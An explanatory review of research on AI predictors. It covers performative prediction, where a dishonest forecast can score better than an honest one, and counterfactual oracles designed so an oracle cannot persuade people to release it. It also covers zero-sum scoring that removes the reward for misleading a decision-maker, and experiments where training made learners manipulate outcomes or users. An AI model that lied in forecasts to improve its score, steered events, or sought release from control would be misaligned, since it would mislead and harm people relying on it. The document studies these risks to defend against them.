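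Taylor's main concern was a predictor that plans well but misjudges what people want. Suppose the city asks it what plan the flood office would produce after two weeks of work. The predictor guesses the office's objective and then plans towards it. If it guessed that the office mainly wants to keep ships moving, when the office mainly wants dry streets, it would produce an excellent plan for the wrong purpose, and the office might carry it out. Taylor believed that a very accurate predictor would be safe and that a somewhat accurate one might not be. She was trying to present the strongest version of the argument and said she wasn't completely convinced by it.

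In that example the harm comes through people who act on an answer, and the predictor has no reason of its own to see the plan carried out. A predictor of expert research may well need an internal planner, and Christiano noted that developers who get one from training won't know how it works. That is a good reason for caution about such systems, but it gives little reason to expect a rain forecaster to start renting machines, because predicting rain requires so little planning.

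### A player outside the game and a player inside it

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to affect. Alexei may choose a move to find out which game he is playing, but he never tries to change the way he thinks, because his brain isn't part of the game. Emmy is made of the same materials as everything around her, so she can change herself just as she can change other things.

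The metareasoning forecaster differs from both. Unlike Alexei, it makes choices about its own thinking. But it treats its thinking as a second game with a short list of moves, and it stands outside that game too. It can choose simulation A without knowing that A runs on a processor in a city office, or that other processors exist. Once its model of the world includes those facts, running A in the office, running it on somebody else's machine, and rewriting it to run faster become three ways to do the same thing.

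Every program, including a thermostat's, is physically in Emmy's position, so being part of the world isn't enough to make a system an agent in it. The system also has to represent its own computing as something that happens in the world, and use that fact when it chooses what to do next.

*Embedded Agency* also describes how a subgoal can come to conflict with the goal it was meant to serve. An agent that wants to save the world may spend much of its time thinking about how to make money. If it creates a sub-agent that wants only money, the sub-agent may propose plans that make money and destroy the world. Something similar could happen on a small scale in the city if the forecaster builds a component to secure computing time and scores it by the hours it obtains. The forecaster will stop wanting computing time once more of it wouldn't improve the forecasts, but the component will still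 have a reason to collect hours. A forecaster that keeps to its list can still cause trouble this way if the list includes building new components.

### Whether freer systems predict better

Developers may also put outside actions on the list themselves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that competition will push them to do so. Gwern uses "tool" for a system like Karnofsky's, which only informs people, and "agent" for one that takes actions and learns from their results. Gwern claims that agents will be better than tools even at prediction, because a system can learn what to compute and what to learn from by the same methods it uses to learn to act.

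Gwern describes the choices a neural network can make about what to compute, starting inside the network and moving out to the world. While it answers a question, it can choose which parts of the input to look at and how long to compute. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how much to adjust itself after each one. It can also request new examples, help to design other networks and run experiments in the world. Gwern sees no sharp boundary between the algorithm and its environment, only layers, and expects a system to do better the more layers it can model and control.

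Choosing data can bring large gains. Suppose rain follows whenever the evening air pressure is below some exact threshold, and the forecaster has to find that threshold to within a thousandth of the scale. With records drawn at random, it will need roughly 1,000. If it can choose which record to look up next, it can halve the remaining range each time and will need about ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result with this pattern for a toy problem. Another example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself and trying positions that never appeared in the human games.

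Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent that chooses only to communicate is a tool, so an agent can do as well as a tool when other actions don't help and better when they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The first condition matters a lot in practice. In the table above, adding the rental raises the best value from 0.07 to 0.13, as the proof leads us to expect. But suppose the forecaster's estimate is wrong, and the finer simulation really lowers the loss only to 0.24. The rental then has a value of −0.02, and the forecaster would have done better without that option. Adding options can therefore hurt a chooser that is still learning, though it can't hurt a perfect one. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, may need more data and can need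 much more computing to train, but expects them to win in the long run as hardware and datasets grow.

Another weakness is that most of Gwern's evidence concerns choices inside the computer. AlphaGo, for example, explored new positions on a simulated board. In an online discussion of the essay, a programmer who worked in high-frequency trading argued that choosing training examples is very far from full autonomy, and that developers can let systems take many kinds of action without much risk. Trading firms already run highly autonomous programs but allow them only a narrow range of actions. Somebody replied that trading may be a special case, and that a company would find it much harder to write down the limits for an AI that manages people.

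A different critic accepted that people will build agents but doubted that the intelligence comes from agency. The critic thought it comes mostly from training on fixed data to make predictions, and gave the example of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. In that case, the critic claimed, 99.9 per cent of the computing went into a predictor of text, and a light adapter on top turned it into a chatbot. This is good evidence that a system can learn a great deal from data it didn't choose. It is weaker evidence about models that developers train more heavily by reinforcement learning, and it doesn't rule out that the same predictor could have been better with some choice over its data.

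Gwern's economic argument doesn't depend on any of this. People want the result, and advice is only a step towards it. If human review takes half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed, so there is a strong incentive to remove the human. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise says that AI companies are trying to make their systems into agents because users want agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's own advice can lead to the same result. The best plan for a task makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI. If a flood office asks how best to keep the streets dry, the AI may therefore recommend that the office let it run the barrier.

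The word "want" in these two titles is a figure of speech. In each case people give the system its new powers, as they already do when they let AI forecasters search the web. Gwern makes a good case that many developers will do this, but a weaker case that a predictor will try to take outside actions that nobody has offered it.

### What else the forecaster would need

Even if the engineers never put the rental on the list, the forecaster could still end up renting machines, but only if several other things were true of it.

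The AI would need a way to come up with new options, and a single entry such as "write a program and run it" might be enough. Like Emmy, it would have to know that its computing happens on a machine in the world. If the rental involved several steps, it would also have to consider the steps after the first.

The new option would also need a higher value than the simulations, which depends on its price and on how many forecasts it would improve. If the forecaster counts only tonight's forecast, the rental has a lower value than simulation A at any price above 0.09. But suppose one payment secures the machines for twenty years, and the forecaster counts its loss over all 7,300 nights. The machines then reduce its total loss by 1,168, so even a price of 100 would not deter the forecaster from renting them.

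The engineers can withhold any of these things, but doing so usually makes the forecasts less accurate. A forecaster without the rental loses 0.06 a night compared with one that has it. A city could easily accept that loss in its rain forecasts, but a company competing to sell forecasts might not.

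## Predictions that change the outcomes they describe

A system that engineers have limited to stating probabilities can still affect the world if people act on its forecasts. When a newspaper's AI announces that a bank run is likely, depositors have a reason to withdraw their money, and enough withdrawals will cause the run. A system that picks its forecasts by their expected score can also have a reason to influence events in this way.

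The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that can change reality, including the outcomes they describe. The term is recent in machine learning, but the economist Oskar Morgenstern described the problem in 1928. He argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can make themselves false (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025).

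### Forecasts that agree with their own effects

Let p be the probability of a bank run that the AI announces, and let f(p) be the probability of a run once people have heard the announcement. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is correct after its own effect is counted. Suppose that for one bank

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the AI announces 0.8, the chance of a run becomes 0.6, and if it announces 0.2, the chance becomes 0.3. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

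Other banks can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the AI announces 0.1, most depositors stay calm and the bank survives nine times in ten. If it announces 0.9, they panic and the bank fails nine times in ten. Both forecasts are honest, so telling the AI to be accurate doesn't settle which one it should give.

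There may also be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the cases, which otherwise always occur. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. The example depends on the officials' sudden switch at one half. If f has no jumps, there is always at least one fixed point.

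### Why the best score goes to a false forecast

The expected Brier loss still has its two parts, but now the forecast affects both:

expected loss = (f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part is the gap between the forecast and the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the two parts add up as follows.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Gap part | Unpredictability part | Expected loss |
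|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the AI scores best by forecasting 0. That means announcing that a run is impossible, although one will then happen 20 per cent of the time. The honest forecast of 0.4 has a higher loss.

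In this case the false forecast at least makes the bank safer. But the score doesn't reward safety, as the bank with three fixed points shows. An honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09. If the AI instead announces that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 0.946 and the expected loss is only 0.054, the lowest for any forecast. An AI that only minimized its expected loss would therefore announce a certain run, and probably ruin a bank that would have had a 90% chance of surviving under the honest forecast of 0.1.

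The Brier loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. This assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. John McCarthy stated that assumption in a 1956 paper on such rules, but most later work leaves it unstated.

The AI can reduce its loss by moving its forecast slightly away from the fixed point, which makes the forecast dishonest. If it lowers its forecast for the first bank from 0.4 to 0.39, the chance of a run falls to 0.395. The gap of 0.005 between the forecast and the actual chance adds only 0.000025 to the loss once squared. But whether a run happens has also become slightly easier to predict, which reduces the loss by about 0.001, some forty times as much. Near a fixed point, a small lie adds almost nothing to the loss, so even a weak influence on the outcome can be enough for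 the lie to reduce the loss overall.

Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

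The choice of scoring rule does affect which false forecast scores best. Developers train language models to predict text with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. For the first bank, this score would favour a forecast of about 0.18, after which a run would happen about 29 per cent of the time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained with different strictly proper rules to forecast real events. These rules all favour the same forecast as long as the forecasts don't influence the events. If people started to act on the models' forecasts, the rules would favour different ones.

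All of this applies to a system that compares possible forecasts by their expected score. In a forum debate, *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*, one participant objected, much as Karnofsky did, that a predictor can just apply a formula to past data. Another replied that this works until the data include the results of the predictor's own earlier forecasts, at which point the formula starts to give wrong answers. A better formula has to account for the forecast's own effect, which means looking for fixed points.

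As the reply shows, a predictor can influence outcomes without a motive. If a formula with no goal has to give a single number for the bank with three fixed points, some feature of the formula will determine whether depositors panic. The objection is still correct that such a predictor has no reason to announce 0 for the first bank. Whether training produces predictors that do have such a reason is a separate question.

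### How inaccurate the forecasts can be

The error depends on how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the best-scoring forecast becomes

|f(p) − p| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the largest change in the true chance per unit of change in the forecast. For the first bank L is 0.5 and the best-scoring forecast is 0, so the error can be at most 0.25. The actual error is 0.2. If the AI had a tenth of that influence, the bound would be at most 0.025.

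With only two possible outcomes, designers who know a limit on the AI's influence can make the error as small as they like by using a scoring rule whose penalties grow exponentially across the range of forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. An AI trained this way might forecast poorly wherever the stakes are low, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. If there are several fixed points, the rule also favours the highest or the lowest, so the AI would still have a reason to push for that extreme.

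With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the prediction's influence is weak, the worst-case error under any rule is at least proportional to that influence. This seriously limits attempts to fix the problem by redesigning the score, because many practical questions have more than two answers, such as which of five candidates will win an election.

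To see how large the errors might usually be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear functions from forecasts to true probabilities and computed the forecast with the best Brier score for each. They dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. An AI would be that far off if it gave one outcome about 7 percentage points too much and another 7 points too little. A quarter of the forecasts were off by more than 0.138. The forecasts were on average 0.152 away from the fixed point.

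These errors come from an ideal forecaster with perfect information about how people will react. A real system would have less information, which might make it worse at exploiting its influence. The random functions also don't represent any particular audience, but the simulations show that the first bank isn't a rare exception.

### Keeping the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast

Announcing 0 scores best only if the AI considers how the announcement will change the outcome. Engineers can instead train it on past results. Suppose the AI announces 0 for many banks like the first one, and 20 per cent of them suffer runs. The next version, trained on those results, announces 0.2. Now 30 per cent of the banks suffer runs, so the version after that announces 0.3, and the next 0.35. The forecasts keep rising towards 0.4, the point at which they would match the outcomes and stop changing.

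Regret, the measure that Langosco's critic proposed, is also lowest when a forecast matches the probability that results from announcing it. An AI that announces 0 has an expected loss of 0.20, but a forecast of 0.2 would have had a loss of 0.16 on the same outcomes. The AI's regret is therefore 0.04 per forecast, while an AI that announces 0.4 has zero regret. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, over a long series of forecasts, average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average prediction error does. They also find that prices in a prediction market come close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

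The drawback is that nobody chooses the fixed point for its merits. In the bank example with three fixed points, a series of retrained AIs settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above. The AI isn't aiming for a panic, which makes it safer, but the starting values the engineers happened to set may still lead to one. Any honest predictor with an audience, including a Scientist AI, faces this choice between fixed points.

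Boeken and colleagues propose to change the score by keeping the gap part of the loss and dropping the unpredictability part. For the first bank, a forecast of 0.4 would then have a loss of 0, and a forecast of 0 would have a loss of 0.04. The engineers don't know the true chance of a run, so they have to estimate the gap from repeated cases. If the AI announces p for n similar banks and a share s of them suffer runs, the estimate is

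(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose the AI announces 0 for ten banks and two of them suffer runs. The estimate is 0.04 − 0.16/9, or about 0.022. Subtracting the second term corrects for chance variation, making the estimate right on average for any n of two or more. But the method can't score a forecast about an event that will never happen again under the same conditions. It also gives all three fixed points of the other bank the same perfect score, so it doesn't favour calm over panic.

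### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

The proposal to hide a random share of forecasts, which would penalise steering during training, comes from work on what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They pessimistically assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get its highest reward by escaping human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

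The designers randomly select some of the oracle's answers to erase unread, and an automatic system scores only those. For every other answer, the designers give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off before anyone reads the answer. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when its answer can't influence anybody, so its best policy is to answer as if no one will read the answer.

Suppose the first bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run when the newspaper publishes no forecast. An erased forecast of p then has an expected loss of 0.21 + (p − 0.3)², so the oracle minimizes its expected loss by forecasting 0.3. If the newspaper publishes that forecast, the chance of a run rises to 35 per cent. The published forecast is slightly too low, but its effect on depositors did not improve the oracle's score.

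*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. The paper's theorem implies that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. To act on the incentive, the system also needs a path from its answer to that thing. An ordinary question-answering system has both paths, because its answer affects the state of the world when people read it, and the state of the world affects its reward.

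The counterfactual oracle's reward never depends on an outcome that its answer could influence. When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens. The reward depends on the outcome only when the designers erase the answer unread, so the answer cannot affect the world.

Training on a fixed record also prevents a system's answers from affecting the outcomes used to score them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a stock predictor that learns from prices set after traders have seen its forecasts. That predictor could announce that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, scare off investors, and get full reward when the company collapses.

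However, a diagram is reliable only if its arrows are correct. If the oracle could tamper with the automatic scorer, it would have another path to its reward, so Armstrong and O'Rourke have to assume that it can't. The diagrams also assume that a system maximises its reward, which a trained network may not do. Rubi and Johannes consider counterfactual oracles much safer than ordinary ones only to the extent that training makes them ignore the consequences of their answers. They add that the versions people know how to build are less safe than some that nobody yet knows how to build.

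Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea's accuracy on a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If investors did see it, the actual profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased unseen, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For the best company, a perfectly trained network would forecast 25, and publishing that would raise the profit to 32.5. The only published forecast that would come true is 43.75, so full accuracy would require the oracle to push the profit much higher.

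### Whether anyone wants a forecast for a world without the forecast

A prediction about a world where nobody has read it can still be useful to people who have, when they need to know what will happen if nobody intervenes. A participant in the forum debate asked who would be likely to kill someone tomorrow in a world with no oracles. The police could use a list of those people to prevent the murders, and every name on it might then turn out to be "wrong". *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions, which fail to come true because people act on them.

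For other questions the counterfactual answer can be useless, because the more people depend on a predictor, the more their behaviour changes when it gives no answer. Suppose the flood office relies on a nightly forecast and closes the harbour barrier as a precaution whenever none arrives. If it asks a counterfactual oracle for the chance that the barrier will be shut at midnight, the oracle will correctly answer that this is almost certain, because the office shuts the barrier on nights when the designers erase the answer. Ship captains who plan around this forecast will be misled on every normal night.

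The designers have to keep the erased cases realistic in other ways. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, doctors must give the treatment after an erasure, or the scorer will have nothing useful to compare the answer with.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests that a predictor of a series of observations can make two forecasts, one assuming that people will see it and one assuming that they won't, and that the difference between them can serve as a warning. For the first bank, the forecasts would be 0.4 and 0.3 if both are honest, so publication would account for 10 percentage points of the risk. For the bank with three fixed points, a published forecast of 0.9 and an unread forecast of 0.2 would suggest that the announcement was causing the panic. The comparison shows how much influence a forecast has, but people still have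 to decide whether to publish it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle whose answers people do read before it is scored. They limit it to a list of answers they believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no", and reward it for one answer at a time. This prevents the oracle from writing an elaborate message to persuade someone to release it, but it doesn't prevent a self-fulfilling "yes" about the bank run. They warn that this design is worst for questions where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. Splitting a longer answer between two oracles may bring the danger back, since two harmless halves can combine into a harmful message.

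### Forecasts for each possible response

People can avoid some of these problems by asking what will happen under each response they might make. In the Covid-19 example, no single forecast could be right, but two conditional forecasts can: there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both stay true whichever one the officials act on. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if people know only which things affect which, they can be sure a correct forecast exists only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response.

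Conditional forecasts create a new reason to lie, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. In a version of their example about a bank, a regulator chooses between two rescue plans: a loan, which would save the bank with probability 0.5, and a merger, which would save it with probability 0.25. If the AI reports both probabilities honestly, the regulator chooses the loan and the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the AI claims that the loan has only a 0.2 chance of working, the regulator chooses the merger. The AI's forecast for the merger is correct, and its expected loss falls to about 0.19. The lie halves the bank's chance of survival, and because nobody tries the loan, the false forecast is never tested.

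The regulator could deal with this by rewarding the AI for how well the chosen plan turns out. But that requires writing down everything the regulator cares about, which is one of the problems people hoped to avoid by building a mere predictor. The regulator could also choose a plan at random now and then, so that every claim has some chance of being tested, but it would then sometimes have to carry out plans it knows to be terrible.

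*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes using two or more predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If the chosen plan has a predictable outcome, all the predictors' scores rise by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the gain. In the simplest version, the regulator believes the most favourable forecast for each plan.

Suppose both predictors tell the lie about the loan. The regulator chooses the merger, both predictors have the same loss, and each nets zero. If one of them instead reports honestly that the loan has a 0.5 chance of working, the regulator believes it and chooses the loan. The honest predictor then has an expected loss of 0.25, while the other, which said 0.2, has an expected loss of 0.34, so the honest predictor gains a net 0.09 and the liar loses the same amount. A predictor that exaggerates also loses. If it claims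 that the merger has a 0.6 chance of working, the regulator tries the merger, and the exaggerator loses about 0.12 to its honest rival.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its own report, the regulator chooses the best plan and gets honest forecasts for it. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only these zero-sum rules can achieve this. Forecasts for the rejected plans may still be somewhat inaccurate unless the regulator sometimes chooses those plans at random. It can limit the random choice to plans it finds acceptable.

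Competition could make forecasts worse if it rewards only first place. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a contest to predict a series of coin tosses. A hidden fair toss determines whether every later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads or a two-thirds chance of tails. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 2/3, another always gives it 1/3, and a calibrated one gives it 1/2. The calibrated forecaster has the best score on average, but in a long contest one of the other two will almost certainly come first. Developers who keep only the top-scoring model would therefore select one that gambled on the hidden toss, even though the forecasts don't affect the tosses. Hudson's rule avoids this by rewarding the size of the lead instead of first place.

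Hudson also ran experiments in a simulated world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the training reward each model for its influence on the decision. Without a safeguard, the model became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because it steered the choice towards easy cases. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising.

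In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Removing the reward for influence reduced the manipulation, but a zero-sum score between two different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further. Hudson suspects this is because the decision-maker then tried a wider range of actions.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy world in which the designers could list every action. The proofs also assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. In the experiments, the two predictors stayed honest even though their forecasts differed somewhat, but Hudson has not proved that predictors with very different information would do the same. The score gives a predictor no reason to compete if it has another goal that it values more.

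The list of responses must also be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying the meals. A predictor could say that the professor won't enjoy lunch at one of them, and the professor might then order something cheap there and dislike it. Adding each dish makes the list much longer, but the professor can search it by comparing one half of the options with the other, then repeating this with the better half. A thousand options would take about ten comparisons. A regulator facing a bank run would have to list its possible responses in similar detail, along with anything depositors might do after hearing the forecasts.

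## What experiments and deployed systems show

An accuracy score can reward a predictor for changing events, but the predictor may never learn to change them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that whether it learns depends partly on the training method. They call an incentive "hidden" if some behaviour would improve the score but the learner wouldn't pick it up even with unlimited training. Their experiments show that a seemingly harmless change to the training can cause the learner to pick up such behaviour.

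### Learners that made their own task easier

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so 0 would be the best prediction for each if predictions had no effect on the numbers. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both then has an expected loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its loss on that number but has no loss on the first, for a total of about 1.25.

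Ordinary gradient descent almost always produced honest learners. Each adjustment depends only on the error in the current prediction, which pulls the second prediction back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They didn't change the loss, but large populations often learned to predict more than 0.5. A learner that happened to make its own next step easier had a lower loss, so the procedure copied it.

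The second test was whether engineers could prevent this by making the learner myopic. The learner plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current round but takes a whole point from the next. The designers set the learner to count only the current round, so it should defect. The standard learner did so without population-based training, but learners often cooperated when this training was used, especially in large populations with frequent selection.

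This happened even when the procedure selected learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before, so it tends to have a better score when the procedure selects. Q-learning, another training method, sometimes failed even with a single learner. It estimates the value of each choice from experience, and because it mostly repeats its last choice, it mainly sees the results of cooperating after cooperating and of defecting after defecting. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so an instruction to ignore the future doesn't guarantee a myopic learner.

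Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner makes the next step easier, a different learner benefits. Swapping brought behaviour close to normal in both tests, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The remedy didn't work in the third experiment, a simulated news site where a recommender predicts which type of article each user will click. Showing an article makes the user more interested in that topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by modeling its users better, or by changing which users visit and what they like. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner. It also changed users' interests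 faster and further, and within a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left.

Recommenders might change their users more just because they are more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those from population-based training changed users more than ordinary ones did when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. All the recommenders affected users, because the designers built that effect into the simulation. The experiment shows that selection can increase the effect, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is on a real news site.

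These results support Langosco's critic, who argued that gradient descent doesn't reward steering. They can't test Langosco's own worry about a network that works out how to use its influence, because the learner in the first test has only two adjustable numbers. But they do show that steering can arise without a plan if someone keeps whichever predictors score best in use, a practice that consequence-invariant training rules out.

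### Recommenders and predictors since 2020

Later work on recommenders has looked for ways to detect such effects before deployment. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model of users on records of their past behaviour, then used it to estimate how a new recommender would change their preferences. Designers can choose which changes they consider safe, such as those users would have undergone anyway, and penalise the recommender for causing others. The estimates worked well in simulations. The paper is mainly about recommenders trained for long-term results, which have a direct incentive to make users easier to satisfy. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that training for shorter-term results may not be enough to prevent manipulation, which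 fits the result of Krueger and colleagues' second test.

Hudson points out that predictors could come to steer outcomes without anyone training them to, if economic competition favoured those that did, much as population-based training did. A company that sells forecasts and keeps the models with the best live record is running a slow version of that procedure. Hudson's simulations deliberately rewarded influence, so they show that a model will use influence when training rewards it, but not how often training rewards it by accident.

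### Training a forecaster on outcomes

The closest thing to an AI with accurate prediction as its supergoal is an AI forecaster, a language model that developers train or grade on the probabilities it gives for real events. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method. The model gets a question and only the information available before a certain date, and states a probability. Once the outcome is known, a proper scoring rule grades the forecast. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned high scores. This training improved the Brier score of a model with 32 billion parameters by 27 per cent, halved its calibration error and put it ahead of a model seven times its size.

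*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that models trained on outcomes for too long may start giving forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent. The paper's explanation is that the model has probably stopped searching and reasoning properly, though such forecasts would also be a sign of steering. Developers can counter this by ending the training earlier.

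Some developers also use training to shape how the model gathers evidence. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, built an agent that can search the web, read pages and look up financial data, with filters to remove anything published after a question's cutoff date. They trained it with a Brier reward on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, while the number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. On 265 test questions, the agent scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier loss, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. The difference is too small to show that the agent forecasts better.

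After training on accuracy, the system searched less and forecast better, as we'd expect if it had learned which searches weren't worth making. Training could instead have led it to search more, since information can improve forecasts. The designers chose its tools, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have looked for others. We also can't tell whether it would try to influence events, because the ones it forecast were already over.

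*AlphaBet* (2026) extends the training to research over several dates and grades the decisions at each stage by the final outcome. This gives the model a longer horizon than a single forecast does, though the events have already happened.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents to forecast events that haven't happened yet, so a forecast could affect the outcome it is scored on. The system stores each attempt, waits for the outcome, calculates the reward and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive days of training. Ordinary learning is enough to explain this without any influence on events, and research forecasts with few readers are unlikely to affect them. With a large audience, however, this kind of training could reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts.

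Suppose the training system publishes different forecasts for many banks like the one for which announcing 0 scored better than the honest forecast of 0.4, and reinforces whichever forecasts have the lowest loss. It will then favour announcing 0. Retraining on past outcomes avoids this because it holds each outcome fixed. Developers can restore much of that protection by having the model make several attempts at the same question and grading them all against the same outcome. If the outcome becomes easier to predict, every attempt benefits, so none gains an advantage.

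### What forecasters do before they answer

Today's best AI forecasters take many actions besides predicting, nearly all of them to find or process information. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model studies their reasoning and gives a final probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a demonstration in which FutureSearch's forecaster estimated the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. Three minutes later it answered 7 per cent.

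This research improves the forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a live evaluation in which removing a system's access to search made its Brier loss 3.6 times as large. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for bots, the winners called a language model about 28 times per question and the others about 7 times. A competitive forecaster therefore needs subgoals, or at least subtasks, such as finding a recent news story.

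People still take the more ambitious steps to gather information for forecasters. The British company Mantic gives its forecaster specialised, paywalled data. Another start-up, Preseen, is trying to grade the track records of news pundits so that its forecaster can give more weight to the reliable ones. These systems show that developers will give a forecaster more means of gathering information when this improves its accuracy, but they aren't examples of a forecaster obtaining such means for itself.

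### Accuracy compared with people

The forecasters' accuracy matters because people are more likely to act on a forecaster they trust. It is also evidence about whether a predictor can become very good using only the tools its developers supply.

Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of its top human forecasters in each quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points per question, and only the 8.9-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Cassi AI's system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

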